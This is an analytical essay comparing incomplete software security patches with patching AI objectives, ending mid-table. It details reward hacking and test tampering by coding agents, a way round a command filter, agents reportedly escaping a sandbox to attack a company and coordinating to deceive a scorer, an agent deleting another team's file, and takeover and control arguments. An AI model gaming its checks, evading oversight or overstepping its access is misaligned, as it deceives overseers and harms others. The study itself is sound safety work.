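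But the formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, the flaws that more than one person finds are mostly easy ones, so the estimate leaves out many of the hard ones. A program can still have very many flaws even when current methods can find only a few of them. Firefox looks like an example. Shi and colleagues, whose figures average about 180 vulnerabilities a year, found that the number remaining was falling. Then Claude Mythos Preview found the 271 mentioned earlier. Firefox had added code in the meantime, and the two counts may use different standards, but a model that found so many at once had evidently reached flaws that earlier searches had missed.

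Published flaw densities don't settle the question either. The original OpenBSD code had 8.6 reported flaws per million lines. Vander Stoep's figure for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000, counting only memory flaws. OpenBSD is unlikely to have been a hundred times safer, so much of the gap probably comes from what people counted and how hard they searched.

Complete patches are worthwhile even if flaws are dense, because a variant takes an attacker much less work than an unrelated flaw, a difference that Rescorla's model leaves out. But if flaws are that dense, patching alone won't use up the supply of flaws, which makes changes like Android's more valuable.

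### The flood of 2026

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has presumably about doubled too.

Android is part of the surge despite its success against memory errors. Google fixed 180 Android flaws in September, according to *Androidに四半期に一度の大規模セキュリティ更新* (2026), a report on the Japanese software news site 窓の杜. The same site's *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性* (2026) gives 25 for October and 216 for November. That makes 421 in three months, compared with roughly 290 in all of 2019 by the estimate above, although the two counts may not cover the same components.

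Fixes have fallen far behind discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had been told about, which means about 4% were fixed. If separate searches find the same flaws as often as the dnsmasq case suggests, attackers with similar models can find many of the unfixed ones.

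Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, describes another backlog in *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026). Its system had taken in more than 40,000 findings from over 500 projects and produced more than 2,000 patches. The company says disclosing the flaws responsibly is slower than writing the fixes. Many of the findings affect only old versions. Developers had already fixed all of the first 50 flaws Chainguard planned to disclose, sometimes years earlier, without requesting a CVE.

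In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier expects a dangerous period followed by a safer one. He argues that finding and exploiting flaws currently seems easier than finding and fixing them. Many systems, including household appliances and industrial equipment, also never get patches. In the long run, he expects developers to use AI to search for flaws as a normal part of writing software, leaving few in new releases for attackers with similar tools to find.

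His argument requires only that the remaining flaws be hard to find. That seems plausible for browsers and phones, which update quickly. But he is too optimistic in saying that the 271 Firefox flaws will never again be available to attackers, since some fixes are incomplete and later changes undo others. He also says nobody knows how many flaws exist. If software flaws do become hard to find, he expects attackers to turn to deceiving users and exploiting loopholes, which are things a system allows that its designers never intended.

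Repeated AI searches could test whether the supply is running out. A project could run a model on its code, fix every flaw the model found, and then run the same model again with the same budget. This would hold effort constant, which neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could do. If successive runs found 100, 50 and 25 new flaws, the model would find about 200 in total if the trend continued. If they found 100, 98 and 97, the supply would be far larger. No major project seems to have published such a series yet. A stronger model might also find hundreds more flaws in code where an older one had stopped finding any.

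## Does a patched AI objective fail the way a patched program does?

A patched AI objective sometimes fails the way a patched program does. In the clearest case so far, from 2026, developers removed the solutions to coding tasks from the files on their AI system's machine, and later in training the system began fetching the same solutions from the internet. In other cases, the system switched to an unrelated exploit, or a single patch was enough. Few of the reports give rates, so they don't establish how often this kind of failure happens.

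### The argument for expecting it

When a penalty rules out an AI's first choice, the AI may turn to a similar strategy that the penalty doesn't cover. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy." Its argument is about optimizers, processes that search many options for the one that scores best on some measure.

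Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Then its programmers give it more computing power, and it starts to consider options it couldn't consider before.

| What the AI plans | What the programmers then penalise |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give them cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on a list |
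| Invent a drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcing any mind-altering drug on people |
| Build a separate machine that gives people heroin | Any machine doing so |
| Pay humans to do it | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will |
| Run advertisements for heroin | AIs persuading people to use drugs |
| Alter human brains to make their own opiates | Nothing, because nobody can edit the AI any more |

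After the sixth penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems fixed. The problem returns only when the AI's options expand again. A patch that was complete for a weaker system can therefore become incomplete even if no one changes the patch.

According to Arbital, this pattern should appear only when three conditions hold. The system must choose options by their results, so that whatever made a banned option attractive also favours similar ones. There must be too many options for the designers to list every variant. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, someone who bans the centre square can check that no other square is almost the centre. The designers must also be unable to state exactly what they want. Chess programmers can, because the rules define a win, so they don't need an endless list of banned moves. But if an early chess program kept moving its queen to the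 right-hand edge of the board for some odd reason, banning that might well lead it to move the queen to the left-hand edge instead.

Arbital's only real-world evidence is about people. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often move to the closest legal one.

### From programs to objectives

The argument lines up with incomplete software patches as follows.

| Patched program | Patched AI objective |
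|---|---|
| Root cause | A measure that rewards the wrong thing |
| Patch that blocks the reported attack | A penalty or rule against the behaviour people saw |
| Attacker looking for another way in | The AI's own search, during training or while planning |
| Variant or bypass | The nearest unblocked strategy |
| Repair of the root cause | A corrected measure |

Only parts of this mapping come from the literature. Arbital calls the penalties patches and describes the search and the neighbouring option, but it compares the AI to a person exploiting the letter of the law, not to someone attacking a program. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) distinguishes patches to the wording of a rule from repairs to the reward function, which converts what an AI did into a score. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses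 the language of hackers, exploits and patches for the tests that score AI systems. Combining these ideas into a comparison with failed security patches goes beyond the sources, and showing that the comparison is sound would take evidence about AI systems, which the record of security patches can't provide.

### Six strategies and a ban

Suppose a company trains an AI to run its help desk and scores it by how many tickets (customer requests) it closes each day. The AI has six strategies, with these invented results:

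| Strategy | Tickets closed | Problems solved | Customers who confirm a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close every ticket unread | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Send an automatic reply, then close | 96 | 1 | 1 |
| Close if the customer is silent for ten minutes | 88 | 4 | 4 |
| Split each request into four tickets, then solve it | 80 | 20 | 18 |
| Send the closest standard answer | 60 | 24 | 22 |
| Investigate and solve each problem | 40 | 40 | 36 |

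The AI closes every ticket unread, since that scores 100. When the company bans this, the AI switches to automatic replies. Its score drops by four points, and customers get one problem solved a day. The company needs five bans to reach the last row, and before each one somebody has to notice what the AI is doing. If the AI then discovers that it can close 98 tickets by marking them as duplicates, it will do that, and none of the five bans will prevent it.

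If the company instead leaves all six strategies open but scores the AI by how many customers confirm that their problem is solved, the top three strategies fall to between 0 and 4 points, and solving problems wins with 36. Marking tickets as duplicates would score about zero, even though nobody at the company had thought of it.

In the earlier notation, V contains the five strategies that score higher than honest work on tickets closed, and B contains the banned strategies. The AI picks the highest-scoring strategy in V that isn't in B. Each ban adds one strategy to B, but under the better measure none of the five outscores honest work, so V is empty.

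The numbers in this table were chosen so that the runner-up resembles the winner. An optimizer selects for a high score, whether or not the strategy resembles the banned one. If the AI could score 99 by editing the log of closed tickets, it would do that after the first ban, although editing a log has little in common with ignoring customers. Similar strategies often earn similar scores, so a strategy close to the banned one is a good guess for what the AI will do next, but only a guess. The new measure could also have its own loopholes. For instance, the AI might pester customers until they confirm.

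### Ofria's organisms

The best early case comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with frequent mutations. He needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so whenever one mutated, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

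Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. He changed the test to draw its inputs at random, as the normal environment did. Speeds still rose, though less than before. The organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, and they now performed them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then copy themselves faster in the normal environment.

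The repair that finally worked tracked copying speeds along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. The second behaviour was a close variant of the first, since in both cases the organisms copied slowly in the test and quickly outside it. Ofria's first repair blocked one way of telling the test apart from the normal environment, but speed in a single test still didn't reliably predict speed afterwards. The organisms had many generations to evolve a way around the repair, so this was a fair trial of the argument, although the organisms were very simple.

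Lehman and colleagues also describe a collaboration between William Punch and physicists searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out. They patched the model, and the next results violated another physical law. The physicists then abandoned the project, so nobody knows how many more patches the model would have needed.

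### Coding agents that look up the answer

Developers often train coding agents on real bugs from GitHub. The agent receives a project as it was before the fix and earns a reward if its changes pass the project's tests. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Since the real fix is public, an agent can earn the reward by looking it up. Scoring well without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

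The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba knew that agents could find the fix in a project's stored history. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team removed the links and labels that led there. Later in training, agents reconnected the project to GitHub, or downloaded the history with other commands. The team didn't want to cut off the network, because agents also need it to install software and read documentation. It added a rule instead:

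```
before running a command:
    if it contains a link to a code repository
       and a word such as git, curl or wget:
        refuse, and tell the agent why
```

After reading runs by hand, the team reported that the rule had "effectively eliminated" reward hacking, but the report gives no rates from before or after. The rule also looks fragile by the standards of software security, since a command that assembles the link from pieces wouldn't contain the full link. Still, this is a real near variant, because the agents got the same fix by a neighbouring route, much as the attacker in the picture-fetching example could write the same address another way. Training was also long enough to be a serious search, and the new routes appeared only in its later stages.

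Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the Qwen case as evidence that agents often escalate when developers close one way of cheating. "Escalate" is a little strong for this case, because downloading a fix is hardly worse than reading it in a local file. Rogero also reproduces results from the evaluator METR showing that merely asking a model not to cheat achieves little. A model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts, with or without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

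Qwen's later paper, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), does give rates. By then the team had removed later changes from the stored histories and turned off the network for tasks that didn't need it. It then classified what its agents did during training. One run can fall into several of these categories:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
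| Tampering with the test program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Agents still searched the history in a fifth of runs, but this no longer seemed to help them, while retrieving the solution did. This pattern fits repairs that closed some routes and left others open. However, the table shows only which behaviours correlated with success. Agents may search the history mostly when a task is hard, which would lower the success rate of those runs whether or not the search helped.

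*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes agents that downloaded solutions in the same way. Its developers chose an allowlist of approved services, which blocks downloads from anywhere else however the command is written, but doesn't stop agents from copying solutions already on the machine. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents recovered the original code from build folders, installation packages and software caches. In one early training run, they did this in 12.33% of attempts at one set of tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. So attempts that copied were about five times as likely to earn a reward as attempts that didn't. With a gap that large, training strongly favours any copying route that remains. The developers removed the leaks they had identified, but they don't report how often agents copied afterwards.

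### Code that only looked fast

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to rewrite kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana claimed that some of the new kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the check for correct answers. The system had also found other exploits, and Sakana made the evaluation more robust.

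Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a common trick that was probably similar. The submitted kernel does nothing, but the evaluation program reads the kernel's answer from memory that still holds the correct result.

Seven months later, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) described a rebuilt version of Sakana's system. On 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard test, its kernels were on average 3.13 times as fast as the usual code. When the researchers excluded nearly 90 tasks with flaws that made them easy to exploit, the average fell to 1.49. One of the flawed tasks ended by converting a single number into its share of the total, which is always 1. A kernel that just output 1 appeared to be 124 times as fast.

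The memory exploit got a wrong answer past the check. The second trick isn't a near variant of it, because it gave the right answer to a badly designed task. The two share a cause only if it is described very broadly, as a measure that rewards speed whether or not the work is useful. The company had also changed the system in between, so the new behaviour can't be attributed to the repair alone. The search used only eight proposals per round and under two hours of computing for each kernel, so language models evidently don't need a long search to find weaknesses of this kind.

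*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, describes experiments in the video game StarCraft II in which agents earned points for damaging enemy units. Some of those units had shields that regrew, so the agents let the shields recover and attacked again instead of finishing the units off. After the researchers patched this, the agents broke the simulator itself.

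### Patching until nothing is left

Zhong and colleagues tested whether repeated patching would eventually eliminate the exploits. They first asked three leading models to pass 1,968 computing tasks without doing the work, and 323 tasks (16%) could be passed this way. Some tasks had several unrelated weaknesses, so patching one would leave the others open. For example, one task asked for a working virtual display with three resolutions. The models passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with one that printed the expected answer.

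The researchers then set up a loop in which one model attacks a test, a second patches it, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that the test still accepts real solutions. On KernelBench, they used a fixed reference solution instead of the third model. The next table shows how a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fared against the KernelBench defences without hints.

| Rounds of patching | Attacks that succeeded | Honest solutions accepted |
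|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 98% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% |
| 5 | 61% | 98% |
| 8 | 0% | 98% |

The jump at round 5 happened because the researchers had a model loosen some patches that rejected nearly all honest solutions. Before the loosening, the round-5 defences had stopped all of these attacks, but also every honest solution. Gu and colleagues would call this full coverage with very high disruption.

By round 8 the defences stopped all the attacks and let legitimate code through. But inside the loop, the attacking model could read the test's code, and it was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. The test calculates the speed-up by dividing the standard kernel's running time by the new one's. A well-known exploit tampers with the clock. The attacking model instead gave the standard kernel pointless extra work and scored a speed-up of 93,862 times. The two exploits are near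 variants because both depend on submitted code being able to interfere with the program that measures it.

Patching was less effective on Terminal Bench, a more varied set of tasks. Successful attacks fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest solutions the tests accepted also fell, from 76% to 65%. One task asks the model to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no patch to the test can distinguish the two. In all of this work the researchers told the models to cheat, so the results show which exploits exist but are weaker evidence of which ones a model would learn in training.

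*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tests patching during training. A model trains in simulated settings, such as drug patents and credit cards, and rules are added against the loopholes it exploits. In five settings, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes to the end. In the patent and credit card settings, it kept the same basic exploit and adapted it to the wording of each new rule. The researchers explain that many of the rules targeted the wording of the model's strategy, not the mechanism behind it.

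This is the closest match to Arbital's story. However, later versions of an exploit often scored poorly, so the patches reduced what the model gained. The rules were also machine-made, and a careful human might have written broader ones.

### When developers change the measure

Correcting the measure worked perfectly in the help-desk example, but results in practice have been mixed. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. The new winners were tall poles with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air. They appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. Krcah had replaced the measure instead of banning towers, but a similar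 design still won because the new measure also rewarded height without jumping.

The Qwen team had more success with web pages. When an AI judge scored each page from its code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. The team then built a judge that scores what happens when a program clicks, scrolls and fills in forms on the page. With that judge, code length stayed stable, and the pages scored higher on separate test tasks. The team didn't have to penalise long code, because extra code no longer raised the score by itself.

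Peter Whidden fixed an AI agent's objective by changing only one number. He had trained the agent to play the video game Pokémon Red, rewarding it whenever the screen looked different enough from earlier screens, so it stood in front of animated flowers and water. When he raised the amount of difference required for a reward, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues point out that the cause of the problem was unusually obvious.

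### How hard did the system look?

If a system behaves well after a repair, the loophole may be gone, or the system may not have searched hard enough to find what is left. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) illustrates the second possibility with a judge deliberately built to accept every answer that left out the required box around the result. A model with preparatory training began to exploit this at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned a reward. A model without that preparation gave only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the loophole, even though it was open.

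*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports a similar gap in the training tasks for the language model MiMo. After cleaning up the exploits they knew about, the developers set an agent to look for more. It found many that had never appeared in training and that the clean-up didn't cover. A more capable model might have found them without being told to look. Whidden's agent, by contrast, was a small system playing one game, so its good behaviour after a single repair is weak evidence about what a stronger optimizer would do.

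We can't calculate a failure rate from the anecdotes either. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, and Dharna and colleagues present 26. Both groups were looking for surprises, and a loophole that researchers close at the first attempt usually makes a dull story. Some of these stories do appear. In one experiment, simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous, but the researchers always alternated food and poison, so the animals evolved to eat every other item without looking at it. Randomising the order solved the problem.

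## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

The comparison breaks down most clearly because developers can change an AI's aims, while software vendors can't change an attacker's. A correction that an AI learns from can also cover cases its developers never listed, whereas a code patch covers only what it states. In other ways AI is the harder case, because nobody has an exact statement of what people want from it and some failures might leave no chance to try again.

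### Is there an attacker at all?

A software vendor can limit what attackers can reach but can't change what they want, whereas an AI gets its aims from training, which its developers control. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that this makes computer security a poor guide to training AIs with good values. Attackers adapt to a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks until it blocks almost none. But a training technique that produces good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, doesn't adapt to defeat the technique.

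Pope was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI developers need the "security mindset", the habit of asking how a system could fail. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky says the adversary matters less than optimization, meaning any force that selects for particular outcomes. He imagines a program that takes a kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs. Only about one input in 10^2,300 causes misbehaviour, so trying a billion random inputs a second wouldn't hit one before the end of the universe, but a process that selects for misbehaviour may still find one.

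Pope and Yudkowsky can both be right, because Pope's 99% is a share of training runs, while Yudkowsky is counting the ways one system can go wrong. If developers close 99 of the 100 loopholes in an objective, a long enough search may still end in the last one, even though nothing in the training process adapted to defeat them. For example, the Qwen agents went to GitHub for solutions their developers had removed. A commenter on Pope's essay similarly argues that developers have to reason about what training will find, because it searches for a program that scores well, even though it isn't trying to trick anyone.

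Pope accepts that a seriously misaligned AI would be an adversary, but says that the possibility of one doesn't make current research adversarial. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* also says that the AI shouldn't be an adversary if everything goes right, and calls this "a large 'if'". Pope's concession matters more now than it did in 2023, because people testing AI agents have since faced an adversary, even if it was only after a score. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, recounts how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped from their offline sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

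Some security professionals side with Yudkowsky. elspood (2022), in *Security Mindset*, draws on more than 20 years of attacking and defending software. Every year, elspood reported a cross-site scripting flaw to the same client, and the developers wrote a more complicated filter to block that particular attack. The next year, a different attack got through. elspood sees the same weakness in any list of ways an AI might go wrong, but still recommends making one, because enough examples may eventually reveal the proper fix.

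The client couldn't change the aim that elspood came back with every year. An AI developer could change a system's aim, so Pope is right that developers don't have to accept an endless contest of wits. But his objection doesn't help a developer who only patches the objective, because the aim that made the forbidden option attractive still guides the search.

### Corrections that spread to new cases

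In Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. Armstrong suggests having the robot treat each ban as an example and work out what the bans have in common. He asks whether an AI could learn enough from bans such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" to conclude, without being told, that it shouldn't imprison small children.

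One commenter thinks the story of the vases is unrealistic, because a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break everything else in the shop. That seems right about children, but several rules can fit the same corrections, as when a robot's owner corrects it for breaking a white vase, then a blue vase, then a plate.

| Rule the robot might learn | Explains the white vase | Explains the blue vase | Explains the plate | Robot's behaviour when alone |
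|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't break white vases | yes | no | no | careless with most things |
| Don't break vases | yes | yes | no | careless with plates |
| Don't break fragile things | yes | yes | yes | careful |
| Don't break fragile things while someone is watching | yes | yes | yes | careless |

Three corrections eliminate the two narrowest rules. More corrections of the same kind won't distinguish between the remaining two, because the owner only corrects what they see.

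Another commenter on Armstrong's post argues that neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. This would favour "don't break vases" over a rule about white vases, and "don't break fragile things" over the same rule with an exception. Someone points out in reply that the bad rule is sometimes the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is simpler than any explanation of why they press it. Armstrong later said he no longer really agreed with his post, without saying which parts he had changed his mind about.

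Recent tests suggest that telling AI models in plain words not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 leading models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four showed signs of cheating more because of the instructions. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the system that ran the test. The experiment gave instructions to models that were already trained, so it doesn't show what training against cheating would do.

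The results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, do reflect training. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. According to Faisal, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were at the high end, with 50.9% and 62.8%. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

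Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily have banned these shortcuts one at a time. A rate below 1% therefore suggests that a model has either learned something general about cheating or never learned to cheat. Ordinary code patches don't generalise in this way. When Roundcube's developers added a rule about trailing full stops, for example, the filter didn't get better at recognising hexadecimal addresses.

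However, the differences between models don't show which training method produced the low cheating rates, because the models differ in size, training data, practice tasks and safety training. One developer might have removed the loopholes from its practice tasks so that cheating was never rewarded, while another taught its model by example that cheating is wrong, and both could end up with the same rate. A model could also have a low rate because it recognised the test, or because it was capable enough to finish the task without cheating.

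Knowing who made a model isn't enough to predict how often it cheats, either. Faisal reports rates from 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, all far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, but the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

Evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar gap. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reports that more capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspect that training and alignment techniques are responsible. Finding out which techniques would require training copies of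 one model that differ only in how developers corrected them, then testing the copies on loopholes none of them had encountered.

An AI can also generalise from bad lessons. In August 2026 Anthropic published research in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). An AI that earns rewards through one missed loophole may therefore become less trustworthy in general, whereas an incomplete filter leaves a gap in one place. Learning weakens the comparison with software patches a good deal, but it doesn't always help the developer.

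### No written definition of a breach

For many software flaws, engineers can say exactly what must never happen. For example, a program must not write outside its buffer, and Rust's checks enforce that rule in most code. In a comment on the *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* part of the *Security Mindset* essay, elspood agrees that developers could prove many or even all of the security properties they want from software, but says that for AI, researchers would need formal methods for problems that nobody has yet thought of, let alone specified well enough to test.

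Arbital compares the logic of the two fields. A bridge engineer has to find one design that stands up. A security engineer has to find a design d that survives every attack a:

there is a d such that, for all a, d withstands a.

An AI objective carries a similar burden. If developers expect a measure U to make the AI choose option x, they are claiming that

U(x) > U(y) for every other option y open to the AI.

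Passing every test so far doesn't prove that a patch works, whether it is applied to software or to an AI's objective. But a security engineer can usually recognise a successful attack, while an AI developer may have trouble saying which of the AI's options are bad.

An exact measure doesn't solve this. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed that an AI would do science and create art if its goal was to get better at compressing what it senses. Arbital points out that the AI could score much higher by producing a long stream of encrypted zeros, which looks random and won't compress, and then revealing the key, which lets the stream be compressed to almost nothing. Schmidhuber's measure was precise enough to calculate, but the strategy that scored highest on it had nothing to do with art or science.

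Examples labelled by people may not fill the gap. The set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary, as Arbital says, even though "poisonous" is one word. According to Arbital, human values are probably at least as hard to mark out, so the labelled examples would leave many bad options uncovered.

Pope argues that in deep learning, success at instilling a behaviour roughly follows the amount of data that demonstrates it, and that there are many examples of people acting on human values. On this view, developers don't need a written definition of those values. Pope adds that an AI can have good values without behaving well under every possible input. Extreme pain or hunger could make any human act badly, and we don't conclude that all humans have bad values.

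Software flaws are not always clearly defined either. For instance, whether Microsoft's February patch for Windows Shell was complete depended on how one stated the flaw. An AI objective is more like that case than like a buffer overflow. Software and AI still differ, but the difference makes things worse for AI, because without a definition of the bad options, nobody can prove that a patch has closed them all.

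### Failures that allow no second attempt

Microsoft could patch JScript five times because each attack left it able to write another patch. Yudkowsky fears that AI developers won't always have that chance. His *AGI Ruin* compares their position with the early history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a complicated, fragile component called a sigmoid, until researchers adopted a simpler one that outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger. He expects people to build the first really dangerous AI with the equivalent of sigmoids, because they won't yet know the simple methods that work. He doesn't say that the problem would be impossible to solve with a hundred years to work on it.

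In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) links a first critical try to the first point at which AIs could disempower all humans if they tried. He says people can still learn from lesser failures, for instance by catching AIs that attempt a takeover. Practising where the stakes are lower also sometimes lets people get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes similar arguments from Paul Christiano, who expects a lot of useful feedback from experiments before any critical try, and Sam Marks, who says AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it.

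elspood predicted in 2022 that alignment researchers probably wouldn't see several real examples of each type of failure, as the software industry had with cross-site scripting. For cheating, that prediction has aged badly. AISI finds it in every capability evaluation, and after the attack on Hugging Face everyone involved could still investigate and make changes. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* goes further and makes second chances into a strategy. It proposes safeguards that would let developers notice and correct a misaligned model even after they had deployed it.

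People still disagree about whether lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones. In a hypothetical example from Arbital, a happiness-seeking AI seems fixed until its options grow. If that happens in practice, a developer could have years of experience with failures and still be unprepared for the most serious one.

AI and software are much alike on this point when people can recover from failures. When they can't, the software record is more worrying, because small failure rates add up. Suppose a system needs 20 repairs and each has a 3% chance of being incomplete, which is near the low end of the estimates for security fixes. If the repairs fail independently, the chance that all 20 are complete is 0.97^20, or about 54%. A software vendor can accept those odds because it can fix any incomplete repairs later.

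### Repairing the objective at its root

Yudkowsky's example of a thorough repair is the way websites store passwords. A nervous programmer might hide the password file, encrypt it, and hide the key somewhere else, but all of these steps depend on an attacker failing to read something. A better programmer stores only a one-way hash, a scrambled version that the site can check a login against but can't turn back into the password. An attacker who reads the file still has no password to type in. The lesson for AI in Yudkowsky's dialogue is that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, rather than rely on clever barriers to make it fail.

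One way to follow this advice is to correct the measure so that bad options stop scoring well. Pope puts it as "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions" and admits that this isn't easy, since modern systems often learn from reward functions whose details their creators don't know. A commenter asked whether the proposal amounted to using the true reward function. Another objected that an AI that never earned a reward for a bad action in training might still find one later, in a situation unlike its training.

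The work is mostly in judging results. A help desk can easily count closed tickets, but finding out whether customers' problems are solved takes time and depends on their replies. For some jobs, the answer comes far too late to train on. If an AI gives pension advice to a 30-year-old, nobody will know for decades how good it was. The new measure can also have loopholes, as Krcah's toppling creatures showed.

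A second approach is to permit only approved kinds of action. Yudkowsky's dialogue recommends that the AI wait for an operator to approve a new method, so that safety doesn't depend on the operator stopping it in time. An AI that discovered a powerful new ability in a millisecond would still have to wait. Arbital likewise recommends limiting the AI to a set of approved strategies over banning individual strategies from a set that keeps growing.

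Limiting an agent to approved kinds of steps takes up people's time and gives up useful surprises. If an agent proposed 200 new kinds of steps a day and each took five minutes to review, the reviewer would need almost 17 hours. Approved steps can also combine into something nobody approved, as when coding agents recovered solutions from the software packages they were allowed to use. elspood spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of mistakes impossible and found practical ones for only about 80% of flaws in web applications. Many worked by taking powerful functions away from programmers, a restriction that elspood doubts would be acceptable in most AI research.

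Developers could also limit how hard the system searches. Suppose an AI considers options at random and takes the one that scores highest. One option in 1,000 solves the task honestly, and one in 10,000 is a loophole that scores higher.

| Options considered | Finds an honest solution | Finds a loophole | Ends up using an honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 57% |
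| 10,000 | over 99% | 63% | 37% |
| 100,000 | over 99% | over 99% | under 1% |

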